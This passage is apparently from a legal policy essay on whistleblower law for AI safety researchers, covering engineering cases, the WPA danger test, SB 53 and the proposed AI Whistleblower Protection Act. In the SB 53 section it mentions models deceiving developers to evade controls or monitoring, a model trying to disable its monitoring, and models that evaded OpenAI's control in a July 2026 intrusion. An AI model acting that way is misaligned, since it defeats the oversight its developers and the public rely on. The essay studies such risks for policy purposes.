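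A code of conduct is more persuasive when the state has adopted it. State boards license professional engineers and can discipline them for breaking the board's rules of conduct, so an engineer dismissed for obeying those rules can argue that her employer punished her for following the law. Many engineers in industry have no licence, however, and AI researchers have no licensing body. They need no professional qualification to train or test a frontier model, so they cannot lose the right to do that work by keeping quiet about a danger.

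The nearest equivalent for an AI researcher is the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a voluntary society. Its 2018 version requires computing professionals to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and says whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act. It also warns that misguided reporting can do harm. The tester could use this code as evidence that her conduct was normal for her profession, but a California court would be unlikely to treat it as public policy, because the state closely ties the exception to legislation and regulations.

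Mehlman's case suggests that AI researchers may benefit more from technical standards than from a licensing body. He won because he could compare a measured concentration with an agreed limit. A widely accepted limit on how much a model may assist an attack would help a tester more than a general duty to protect the public would, even if the limit were not legally binding.

### The DC-10, Challenger and Titan

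Employment law played little part in some of the best-known warnings. In June 1972 a rear cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and the pilots barely managed to land. Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, which built the fuselage and its doors for the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. Two weeks after the blowout, he warned his superiors in a memo that it seemed "inevitable" that more doors would come open in the next 20 years, and that he expected this would usually destroy the aircraft.

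The DC-10 was lawful to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified it and, after Windsor, relied on the manufacturer to recommend repairs, although it could have ordered them. Convair's managers did not dispute Applegate's technical argument, but they worried that their company might have to pay for the changes if they raised it, and they took the matter no further. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door after leaving Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Applegate's memorandum came to light in the litigation that followed.

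Convair did not fire Applegate, so a law against retaliation would have had nothing to remedy. It might have helped only by making him more willing to go to the regulator, and no one can know whether he would have gone.

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he warned a vice-president in writing that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints could fail and cause a catastrophe. On 27 January 1986 he and other engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. No law set a minimum temperature for a launch. NASA officials objected to the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart shortly after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

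Boisjoly gave his documents to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He said that the company then cut him out of meaningful work and that colleagues shunned him. He went on medical leave later that year and never returned. Like the OpenAI employees who complained to the SEC, he tried to turn a safety warning into a financial claim, suing Thiokol and alleging among other things that it had defrauded the government. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 1988.

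David Lochridge, director of marine operations at OceanGate, used a whistleblower procedure. The company was developing Titan, a submersible for trips to the wreck of the Titanic. In early 2018 he wrote a report on its safety and argued that the hull needed more testing. Coast Guard investigators, quoted by OGV Energy, found that Stockton Rush, the chief executive, and other senior officials received his recommendations with "strong resistance and disdain". According to a transcript in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, Rush told him at a meeting that January that "there has to be some confidence in senior management", and the company fired him.

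In February Lochridge complained to OSHA that OceanGate had dismissed him for voicing concerns about the development and testing of Titan's first hull. OceanGate sued him in response, accusing him of breaking a confidentiality agreement, according to CBS News. The two sides settled before any court decided whether the dismissal was lawful. In June 2023 Titan imploded on a dive to the Titanic and killed five people, including Rush.

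The Coast Guard reported in August 2025 that OceanGate had used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff and contractors from raising safety concerns. It also found that OSHA had failed to follow up Lochridge's complaint properly. According to The Maritime Executive, better communication between the two agencies might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its Titanic expeditions. Lochridge said at the 2024 public hearings that the tragedy might not have happened if OSHA had tried to investigate, according to Al Jazeera's *Titan implosion could have been prevented, says OceanGate ex-director*.

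The reference to compliance suggests that Titan was only partly a lawful danger. The rules for submersibles had gaps, which is why the investigators recommended extending them, but OceanGate was apparently not following all the rules that did apply. A law that protects only reports of violations might therefore have covered at least some of what Lochridge reported. He had also reported to a recipient that the law recognised, but the follow-up failed, and extending protection to reports of lawful dangers would not have fixed that.

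### OpenAI's "adult mode"

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which Sam Altman had announced in October 2025 and which would produce erotica for age-verified users. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination, which she denies. Thubron (2026) reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that the company praised her contributions and denied any link between her objections and her dismissal.

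Providing erotica to adults is generally lawful, so section 1102.5 would probably not cover Beiermeister's objections, even if they were the reason for her dismissal, unless she had reasonable cause to believe that the product would break a specific rule, such as one protecting children, and said so.

Members of an advisory council on well-being had also asked OpenAI to reconsider, and in March 2026 the company put the product on hold indefinitely after resistance from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). That lends some support to her judgement of the product, but it does little to explain why OpenAI dismissed her. The judges in *Geary* drew opposite conclusions from a similar sequence of events. Roberts thought that withdrawing the casing proved the company knew Geary was right, while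 the majority thought it made spite less likely, since a company that had taken his advice had no obvious reason to punish him.

Like OpenAI, Mobil gave misconduct as its reason for dismissing an employee who had recently objected to a product. But the jury in Mehlman's case heard ten days of evidence, including testimony from the managers who decided to dismiss him. Press reports about Beiermeister contain no comparable evidence, and the outcome of Mehlman's trial does not show that OpenAI's explanation is false.

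### Why the best-known cases are misleading

Applegate, Boisjoly and Lochridge are famous because people died after others ignored their warnings. Textbooks do not usually mention engineers who gave similar warnings about products that then worked well. Nobody seems to have counted such warnings, so the famous cases cannot show how often engineers who predict a disaster are right.

The tester's estimate shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 testers each warn about a different release, and each release independently carries a 1% chance of leading to an attack. On average there will be one attack, and the tester who warned of it will become well known. But there is a 37% chance that there will be no attack, and then all 100 testers will look like alarmists even though they were all correct about the risk.

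Hindsight also makes the evidence look stronger than it did at the time. Before Challenger's last flight, all 24 shuttle missions had come back safely, and hot gas had leaked past a seal on a warm launch as well as a cold one. Lochridge had criticised Titan's first hull. According to the full investigation report by the U.S. Coast Guard (2025), OceanGate later replaced that hull after it was damaged, and the second hull imploded. Lochridge may well have been right about how the company tested its vessels, but the accident did not directly test his opinion of the first hull.

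Geary may have been wrong. U.S. Steel denied that it had withdrawn the casing because of him, and offered to prove that customers had used it for several years without incident. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania noted this in a footnote but considered it irrelevant at that stage. Because Geary's claim never reached trial, no court determined whether the casing was dangerous.

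## The "substantial and specific danger" test

George Geary lost because he could not point to a clear public policy against selling a casing he thought was dangerous. Most federal civil servants with a similar worry can rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA), which protects some warnings of danger even when nobody has broken a law. Judges have interpreted its danger clause for decades, so it is the best available evidence of how a danger trigger works in practice. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommended the clause's wording to Californian policymakers as a possible model for AI.

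### The wording and its origin in 1978

Subsection (b)(8) of *5 USC 2302* forbids officials to punish an employee for disclosing information that she "reasonably believes evidences" any of five problems. One is a violation of a law, rule or regulation. The others are gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Frank Bordell had to prove both a violation and a danger under New York's old law. Under the federal test, he would have needed only a reasonable belief that his information showed one of them.

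The clause does not say who must receive the disclosure, so it can protect an employee who talks to a newspaper. It excludes information that a law specifically forbids her to disclose, or that an executive order keeps secret for reasons of defence or foreign policy.

Congress first enacted the danger clause in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The Senate committee responsible for the bill explained in its report that a danger had to be both substantial and specific. It said the clause would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained in general terms that the agency was not doing enough for the environment.

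The engineer in this example identifies a fault in a piece of equipment, whereas the EPA employee only says the agency should do more. The committee did not say how likely an accident had to be. A reactor with an inadequate cooling system might run for decades without a disaster, so the example suggests that a warning can qualify even if the harm is improbable in any given year. Courts have often quoted the passage, but mainly to decide how precise a warning must be.

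The 1978 law also created the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The law did not work well at first. When Congress debated the WPA in 1989, Senator Carl Levin cited surveys in which 70% of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). The WPA made retaliation easier to prove and let employees take their own cases to the Board if the Special Counsel closed the investigation or took more than 120 days. An employee who loses before the Board can go to court, and most of the important rulings have come from the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

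### Teresa Chambers and the Park Police

In February 2002, Teresa Chambers became chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols the National Mall and federal parks and parkways around Washington. In 2003 the president's budget office decided not to seek more money for the force, and Chambers told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staff member that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk.

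The *Post* published its article on 2 December. It reported her as saying that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where the force often had only two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. She also said that the force no longer had enough officers to protect the area's green spaces, described plans for unarmed guards at the monuments, and said she had asked for $8 million more for the following year.

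That evening her supervisor, Donald Murphy, told her not to give more interviews without permission. Three days later he put her on leave, and he then proposed to dismiss her on six charges. The Department of the Interior removed her in July 2004. An administrative judge upheld four of the charges. Two concerned her remarks about security and her disclosure of the budget request in the interview. The other two concerned earlier disputes with her superiors, which the department had not acted on until she spoke to the press.

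The Board ruled against her in 2006. It considered her remarks a disagreement about policy, and held that such disagreement is protected only if no reasonable person could defend the policy. In the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), Judge Prost found that the Board had used the wrong test, taken from a case about gross mismanagement, which the statute treats separately from danger. Congress had not meant to treat every danger that results from police budget decisions as a matter of policy alone, even though those decisions always involve a balance of risks.

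Prost then listed factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific:

- how likely the harm is, since a danger that could cause harm only "under speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify;
- when the harm may occur, with a harm in the near future counting for much more than a distant one;
- the nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences.

She wrote that likelihood and timing affect whether a danger is specific, and that the consequences affect whether it is substantial. This division is slightly odd, because a person can describe a very unlikely accident in minute detail. Since a danger must be both substantial and specific, an employer can argue that an unlikely or distant danger fails the test, however many people it could kill. The court set no minimum probability and did not say whether a grave enough harm could make up for a low one.

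The case went back to the Board, which then had two members. Both upheld Chambers's dismissal, but they disagreed about whether any of her remarks were protected. Chairman McPhie thought those about the parkway and the green spaces were, while Vice Chairman Rose thought none were. Chambers appealed again.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), Judge Dyk of the Federal Circuit held that the parkway remark was protected. More traffic accidents were plainly a serious danger, and Chambers had given both the cause, a cut from four officers to two, and the result. The danger was not speculative because the accidents had already happened. She reasonably blamed the staffing, given her expertise and Murphy's own acceptance that patrol numbers could affect traffic safety. The whole charge about security remarks failed because the department had based it partly on this protected statement.

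Chambers argued that the budget figure was part of a single warning that a lack of money caused a shortage of officers, which in turn caused accidents. Dyk disagreed because the figure itself revealed no danger. An employee can therefore be disciplined for one sentence of an interview even if it explains another sentence that is protected.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, with two new members, finally ruled in her favour in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), just over seven years after the *Post* article. It found that the department would have taken no action against her if she had not made her disclosures, and ordered it to cancel her leave and her removal.

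Chambers's victory may not help people who warn about something that has never happened, because she could point to accidents on a particular road. Even with that evidence, she needed two appeals to establish that a single remark was protected.

### What courts have called speculative

Richard Herman was the chief psychologist at a federal prison camp on an air force base in Florida. The camp had no room of its own for watching suicidal inmates and relied on an informal agreement with the base hospital. In July 1997 Herman wrote to the associate warden urging the camp either to put the agreement in writing or to set up its own room. The prison service transferred him to another prison that September, which he claimed was retaliation.

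Herman lost in the Federal Circuit's *Richard D. Herman v. Dep't of Just* (1999). He had said that because the agreement was informal, there might be a danger if somebody "dropped the ball". The court took this as evidence that the danger was neither substantial nor specific. The camp had not put anyone on suicide watch in at least three years, and Herman could not identify an inmate who needed the room or show a "specific and substantial likelihood" that one would need it in future. GovExec's *Legal Briefs* (1999), a column for federal managers, summarised the ruling as finding the possible harm "too speculative".

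Herman's warning was weak in other ways. The hospital provided a suitable room that the camp could use, and he did not criticise the room or the terms. But the court's use of the three quiet years is less convincing, because a short period without incidents is poor evidence that a rare event will not happen. A camp that needs a suicide watch once every four years on average would still have a 47% chance of going three years without one. Camps prepare for suicide watch because nobody knows in advance which inmate will need it.

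In a later case with much higher stakes, the Federal Circuit in 2017 rejected a claim by an employee named Standley, who had warned that the United States was losing some of its ability to detect nuclear explosions in space. Summarising the case later, the court said he had not shown that harm to public safety was "more than a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future". The ruling is not binding precedent, but it is discouraging for anyone who fears an AI catastrophe. Missing a nuclear explosion could have consequences about as serious as any a civil servant could report, yet the claim failed because the harm had no definite time or likelihood.

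Some employees have won without waiting for an injury. In *Braga v. Department of the Army* (1992), the Board protected a designer of body armour who complained that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than those the army had told him to design against. He believed that soldiers who relied on the armour would be in grave danger of being killed or maimed. In *Johnston* (2008), an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to put people without proper training in charge of safety. The Federal Circuit listed both cases with approval in 2010, although the ruling in *Johnston* was only that the Board had to hear her claim.

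In *Braga*, nobody would be hurt unless an enemy laid a mine and a soldier set it off. The harm depended on a hostile third party, as it does when someone reports that a model could help a terrorist. The difference between Braga and Herman seems to have been that Braga had found a measurable gap between the threat and the protection, while Herman had found only an arrangement that might fail if somebody made a mistake.

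The Federal Circuit summarised the successful claims as involving either actual past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". The word "likelihood" is ambiguous. If it means that harm must be more likely than not, the Senate committee's nuclear engineer probably would not qualify. If it means only a realistic prospect, the summary fits both the engineer and Braga, but employees and managers cannot tell how likely the harm must be.

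### Where a policy disagreement becomes a danger

The 2008 ruling in Chambers's case established that a disclosure does not lose protection just because it criticises a policy. The statute now also has a rule on this. By the early 2000s, Congress had heard complaints that judges were defining whistleblowers too narrowly. The opening remarks at a U.S. Senate hearing described a pattern of such rulings and said that they discouraged people from coming forward. In 2012 Congress amended the WPA and, among other changes, defined "disclosure".

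Title 5 of the U.S. Code excludes communications about lawful, discretionary policy decisions from its definition of a disclosure, unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication reveals one of the listed wrongs. These include a substantial and specific danger. Read literally, the exclusion removes very little, because a communication that reveals none of the listed wrongs would not have been protected anyway. But it confirms that an employee may warn of a danger created by a lawful policy decision.

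It is difficult to separate a disclosure of danger from criticism of the government. Ruth Etzel, a paediatrician and epidemiologist, directed the EPA's office for children's health. In 2018 she learned that a planned federal strategy on lead poisoning would contain no new enforcement measures. That October, after the agency had put her on leave, she told CBS that the government had no intention of doing anything serious about lead in children's environments, and that "our kids will continue to be poisoned". The EPA later demoted her and cut her pay.

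In *Etzel v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Federal Circuit held that her remarks were not protected. Nobody disputed that lead seriously harms children, so the danger was substantial. Judge Stark found her warning more specific than the Senate committee's example of a general complaint about the environment, but less specific than its example of a report about a particular reactor. He concluded that it was general criticism of the agency's priorities, partly because she had not named a specific measure that the strategy or new regulations should have included.

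This last point is questionable. The statutory test is whether an employee has revealed a danger, not whether she has proposed a remedy, and proposing two remedies had not helped Herman. Still, Etzel's remarks would have told a listener very little about which children were at risk from which decision. Chambers, by contrast, had named a road and said how many officers were missing from it. *Etzel* is nonprecedential, so later panels need not follow it, but it shows that a harm can be large, well documented and already happening and still not be specific enough to meet the test.

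AI employees would have to be similarly specific. When Daniel Kokotajlo told Sam Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", he sounded much like the EPA critic in the Senate report. A statement that a named model will help attackers in a particular way, and that a known technique defeats its safeguards, is closer to a disclosure about a cooling system. However, the details that make a warning specific are often the ones the company regards as trade secrets.

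The distinction may also favour warnings about certain kinds of risk. An evaluator can usually name the model, the test and the result. Someone who believes that a company is training more powerful systems faster than it can learn to control them may be worried about a worse danger but have fewer details to give, so her warning will look more like a disagreement about strategy.

### Federal contractors, Illinois and the railways

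The WPA covers government employees, but frontier developers are private companies. Some laws that apply to private employers contain similar clauses, and New York's section 740 uses the same phrase as the WPA. The table compares the WPA with three other laws.

| Law | Workers covered | Danger they may report | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPA | Most federal civil servants | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief |
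| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in Illinois | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Good-faith belief |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | Railway workers | Hazardous safety or security condition | Report made in good faith |

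Section 4712 of title 41 is the most interesting of these for AI. Congress introduced it as a pilot programme in 2013 and made it permanent in 2016. It protects contractors' employees who give certain recipients information they reasonably believe is evidence of a listed wrong. Most of the listed wrongs must be connected to federal money or a federal contract. For instance, the section covers mismanagement only of a contract or grant, and a violation of law only if it is related to one. The wording on a substantial and specific danger doesn't require such a connection.

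A developer that sells its models to a civilian agency is a federal contractor, and one that supplies them through another company may be a subcontractor. On a literal reading, an employee of either could report a danger from a model that the government never bought. The employer would probably reply that Congress wanted to protect federal programmes, not to regulate everything a company does because it has sold some software to the government. That argument has some force, but to accept it a court would have to add words to the danger clause that Congress put in the clauses on either side.

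The recipient of a report matters more under section 4712 than under the WPA. Section 4712 covers reports to members of Congress, inspectors general, federal officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement agencies, and company employees responsible for dealing with misconduct, but not reports to journalists. An employee who suffers retaliation complains first to the agency's inspector general and can later sue in federal court.

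Section 4712 also excludes work for the intelligence agencies. A separate statute in title 10 covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA and uses the same words about danger. The military also pays for some new technology through "other transactions", agreements that are not ordinary procurement contracts, and it is less clear that employees of companies with these agreements have the same protection. An employee of an AI company might therefore need to know what kind of agreement her employer had signed, which most engineers have no reason to find out.

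The Illinois Whistleblower Act, which does not require a government contract, protects an employee with a "good faith belief" that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger", according to Bullock and Arnold. An amendment added this protection in January 2025. Before then, the act mainly dealt with violations of law. "Good faith" most naturally means an honest belief, so an employee may not have to show that her belief was also reasonable. But the danger still has to be substantial and specific, and an Illinois court could easily apply the federal factors to decide whether it was.

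The Federal Railroad Safety Act describes the danger most broadly. It protects "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition", and does not require the hazard to be substantial, specific or imminent. A railway worker who reports a cracked rail does not have to estimate the chance of a derailment.

That works partly because people in the railway industry broadly agree on what a hazard looks like, after long experience with cracked rails, faulty signals and exhausted crews. If a legislature extended the phrase to AI, a company might argue that a model's ability to explain chemistry is not a "condition" in this sense. An employee might answer that any model with safeguards that do not work is hazardous. The railway wording removes the argument about probability, but courts would still have to decide what counts as a hazard.

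### Applying the factors to the test case

The WPA does not cover the tester because she works for a private developer. But suppose a federal laboratory had employed her to test the same model and dismissed her for the same reports.

She would have little trouble with the nature of the harm. If an increase in traffic accidents is a substantial danger, so is an attack that kills between 20 and 200 people. The timing also helps her, because she expects the danger to begin with a planned release and her estimate covers the year after it, not an undefined point in the future as in Standley.

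Her warning is also detailed. She can identify the model, the safeguard, the way around it and the kind of attack it would assist. Her warning is much closer to the nuclear engineer's than to Etzel's. It also resembles the one in *Braga*, since she has compared the safeguard with the threat it is supposed to withstand and found it inadequate.

Her claim is weakest on the likelihood of harm. The employer would quote the 2008 opinion and say that a 1% chance is the very definition of improbable. It would add that the attack requires a user who wants to kill people, gets past the safeguards and then carries out the plan without being caught. She could answer that the Senate committee's example and *Braga* both involved harm that might never happen. The outcome might depend on whether the judge describes the danger as an attack, which will probably not occur, or as a safeguard that users can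 bypass, which her tests prove already exists.

The second description seems closer to how the Board treated the body armour. The Federal Circuit's account of that case mentions no estimate of how many soldiers would step on mines, and the Board evidently did not need one to find the complaint protected. The tester was more careful than Braga in including a probability estimate, but this may hurt her case. If she had written only that users could bypass the safeguards and get substantial help with a bombing, her employer would have had no number to quote. If the test penalises employees for honestly stating a low probability, they have a reason to leave it out, even though the officials who receive their reports need it to decide what to do.

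She would therefore have a serious claim as a federal employee, but she could not be sure of winning. Evidence that people had used an earlier model to plan attacks would help a great deal, because her claim would then rest less on predicted harm and more on the kind of past harm that Chambers could show.

In her actual job, section 4712 may be the best of these laws for her, if her employer has the right kind of federal contract or subcontract. She could argue that her managers were responsible for dealing with the problem and that the state attorney general runs a law enforcement agency. The company could dispute both points and argue that a danger unconnected with its government work doesn't count. A member of Congress or the inspector general of the agency that bought the model would have been a safer recipient, but she would have needed to know that before she reported.

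## How AI laws and bills define a reportable danger

The contractor and railway statutes predate frontier AI, so an employee of an AI company has to argue that they cover her. California legislators wrote SB 53 for people in jobs like the tester's. It protects some employees of frontier developers who report a danger, even if no one has broken a law. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the final version by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and the governor signed it on 29 September 2025.

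The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing information to certain people. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a violation of SB 53's own rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk" (Labor Code section 1107.1).

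The first of these phrases reverses the word order in the federal WPA, which probably makes no difference. California courts do not have to follow the Federal Circuit's rulings on the federal wording, but they would find few others to consult. If they adopted the factors from Teresa Chambers's case, the likelihood of harm would help to decide both whether the danger was specific and whether the risk was "foreseeable and material", as the definition of catastrophic risk requires.

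### Who may report a danger under SB 53

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 53 lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
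- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear how many people the law covers. A large share of a company's staff might qualify on a broad reading, because anyone who works on information security is responsible for preventing the theft of model weights. On a narrow reading, only members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks would qualify. A court may have to decide, and until then an employee outside the safety team cannot be sure that the law covers her if she reports a danger.

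It is unclear whether section 1107.1 would cover someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's old job at OpenAI. He worked on forecasting, which helps anticipate catastrophic risks but is not obviously the same as being responsible for assessing them. An engineer who trains models might be the first to notice that one has tried to disable its monitoring, yet have no responsibility for that kind of problem. She could tell a covered colleague, but section 1107.1 would not protect her for doing so.

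The law also doesn't cover contractors, which LawAI considers a serious gap because frontier developers often hire them to test models and look for weaknesses. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee, but researchers at independent organisations that evaluate models can't make that argument.

An employee who is not covered can still use section 1102.5 to report that the company has broken SB 53, for example by misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaching its own published safety framework. Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and any employee may report a failure to do so. But most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened, so an employee who is not covered often has nothing to report until after a warning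 would have been most useful.

Even a covered employee has to choose the recipient carefully. Section 1107.1 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, although companies send that agency their incident reports and their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An employee who sensibly assumed she should take a warning there could lose her protection.

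### What counts as a catastrophic risk

For the danger trigger, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss of more than $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, a model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
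- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A danger must threaten more than 50 people to meet the casualty threshold. LawAI calls this kind of limit unprecedented and contrasts it with New York's section 740, which can protect a report of significant harm to one person. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, so an explosion that killed 15 people and badly injured 40 would apparently meet the threshold. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, however large it is.

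The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up gradually. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, gives the example of an employee who disclosed early on that some AI models can foster emotional attachment in users and contribute to psychotic episodes. Even if hundreds of people were seriously harmed, each would have had a separate conversation on a different day. A court might treat a faulty model update as one incident with many victims, but that would stretch the ordinary meaning of "incident". The harm would also still have to fit one of the three descriptions of what the model did.

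Those descriptions exclude most harm that people cause with a model's help. They cover the risk that a model shuts down the computers of 100 hospitals without supervision, but not the risk that it does so at the direction of a criminal gang, even though the patients would be in equal danger. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as a gang that gives an AI agent a target and then leaves it alone for a week. LawAI reads the text as excluding attacks that a human directs, but one could also argue that nobody was meaningfully supervising the agent.

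A similar problem arises with weapons. Expert-level help qualifies if it is for a nerve agent but not if it is for a truck bomb. Help below that level does not qualify even for a nerve agent, though it might be enough for an attacker who already has some training.

An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 would have met this part of the definition, because the models evaded OpenAI's control. The scale of the harm would have been harder to establish, because to use the danger trigger she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that such an escape could seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, not just compromise one company's servers.

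SB 53 also excludes three sources of risk. The first is information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. In a dispute over weapons, an employer would point to textbooks and websites, and the employee would have to explain what the model added, such as correcting a user's mistakes. The second is lawful activity by the federal government, so an employee who feared the consequences of a lawful military use of her company's model could not rely on the danger trigger. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

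SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover more models than the rest of the law. They refer to foundation models, which can be much smaller than the frontier models that the company's publication duties mainly concern. A frontier model takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. An employee may therefore report a catastrophic risk from a smaller model, provided that her employer has also trained, or started to train, a frontier model. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI, although the number has probably grown since.

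If she reports to the attorney general, SB 53 protects her report but gives no one new power to stop the release, and it is unclear what will happen next. The attorney general may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, a state agency or the federal government, but LawAI notes that he has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

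The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA; U.S. Senate, 2025) would apply to far more people and dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties, even if their employers do not develop AI. A hospital that used an AI diagnostic system could be liable for dismissing a nurse who reported that the system was dangerous.

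The bill would cover employees' reports of three things. The first is a violation of federal law connected with AI. The second is a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The third is a security vulnerability, defined as a lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

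The trigger for security vulnerabilities is the loosest. The employee does not have to show that a theft is likely, that anyone would be hurt, or that the company has responded badly. Someone who reports a weak password on a server that holds a model's weights would therefore have to prove less than someone who reports that the same model could help to kill thousands of people. Theft of advanced AI is a national-security concern, but it is hard to see why the second report should need more proof.

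The danger trigger has no minimum number of victims, no single-incident rule and no list of approved mechanisms. Whether it would cover Gantt's example of chatbots and psychosis depends on how specific the disclosure is, so Gantt is too confident in thinking that the example would certainly qualify. An employee who wrote that chatbots were bad for vulnerable people could lose because the disclosure was too general, as Ruth Etzel did with hers about lead. An employee who named a model, described its behaviour and produced conversations that had ended in a crisis would have a much better chance.

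The AWPA would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress and people inside the company who can deal with the matter, but not reports to journalists. It would also protect only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. An employer might therefore argue that a worker who gave an agency trade secrets about a danger that broke no law had acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection. The worker could reply that Congress would be unlikely to protect a report but forbid its contents, but one sentence extending the immunity to reports under the bill would avoid the argument.

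### The words "failure to appropriately respond"

The AWPA adds these words to the WPA's test, which requires only a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* but want Congress to delete the added words, which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

Critics object that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and courts might take years to settle the meaning, leaving employees and their lawyers to guess until then. An employer could also cite any response, even a cosmetic one, to argue that the employee had no protection. She would then have to win an argument about the quality of the company's safety work before she could complain about being fired.

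The bill's wording partly resolves the first objection. It protects information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is a violation, which the bill defines to include a failure to respond. She would not have to prove that the response was inadequate, only that she reasonably thought so. This puts her in a much better position than Frank Bordell was in New York, where he needed an actual violation. But she would still need a reasonable belief about both the danger and the response, and she may know little about the response. For example, a tester who can measure how often a safeguard fails may not know that another team is already replacing it.

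A greater problem, which Gitau and colleagues do not spell out, is that the bill may not protect an employee's first report. Suppose an employee discovers a danger and tells her manager, who fires her that afternoon. The company could argue that her report described a danger but no failure to respond, because nobody in charge had known about the danger until she reported it. She might say that firing her was itself the failure, but Bordell tried a similar argument and the court called it circular. On this reading, the bill would be least reliable for employees who go straight to their managers, as most companies want them to do.

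The clause still has some merit. Safety testers look for dangers as part of their ordinary work, so a company that takes testing seriously will regularly get alarming results. If a tester finds a flaw and her managers postpone the release to fix it, an outside agency has little need to hear about it, and the company has a fair interest in keeping the details private. The clause separates this case from one where managers read the result and proceed without fixing the flaw. It also gives employees a reason to let the company try to fix the problem first, as the "Right to Warn" signatories were willing to do once an adequate anonymous process existed.

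This definition may even be broader than the WPA's in some ways. The danger need only be one that AI "may pose", which seems to allow more uncertainty. The text also does not specify whose failure it must be, so an employee could perhaps report that her company had ignored a danger in a model it was using from another developer.

These advantages matter mainly when a report goes outside the company. Congress could keep them by requiring a reasonable belief in an inadequate response for external reports, while protecting any internal report of a substantial and specific danger. Deleting the words would be simpler and would bring the bill closer to a test courts already know. Gitau and colleagues accept that the wording may have been a harmless drafting choice, and the bill's sponsors could change it without altering the bill's purpose.

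### The bill's progress and its rivals

Senator Grassley tried to pass the AWPA by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips the usual debate, but a single senator can block it. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

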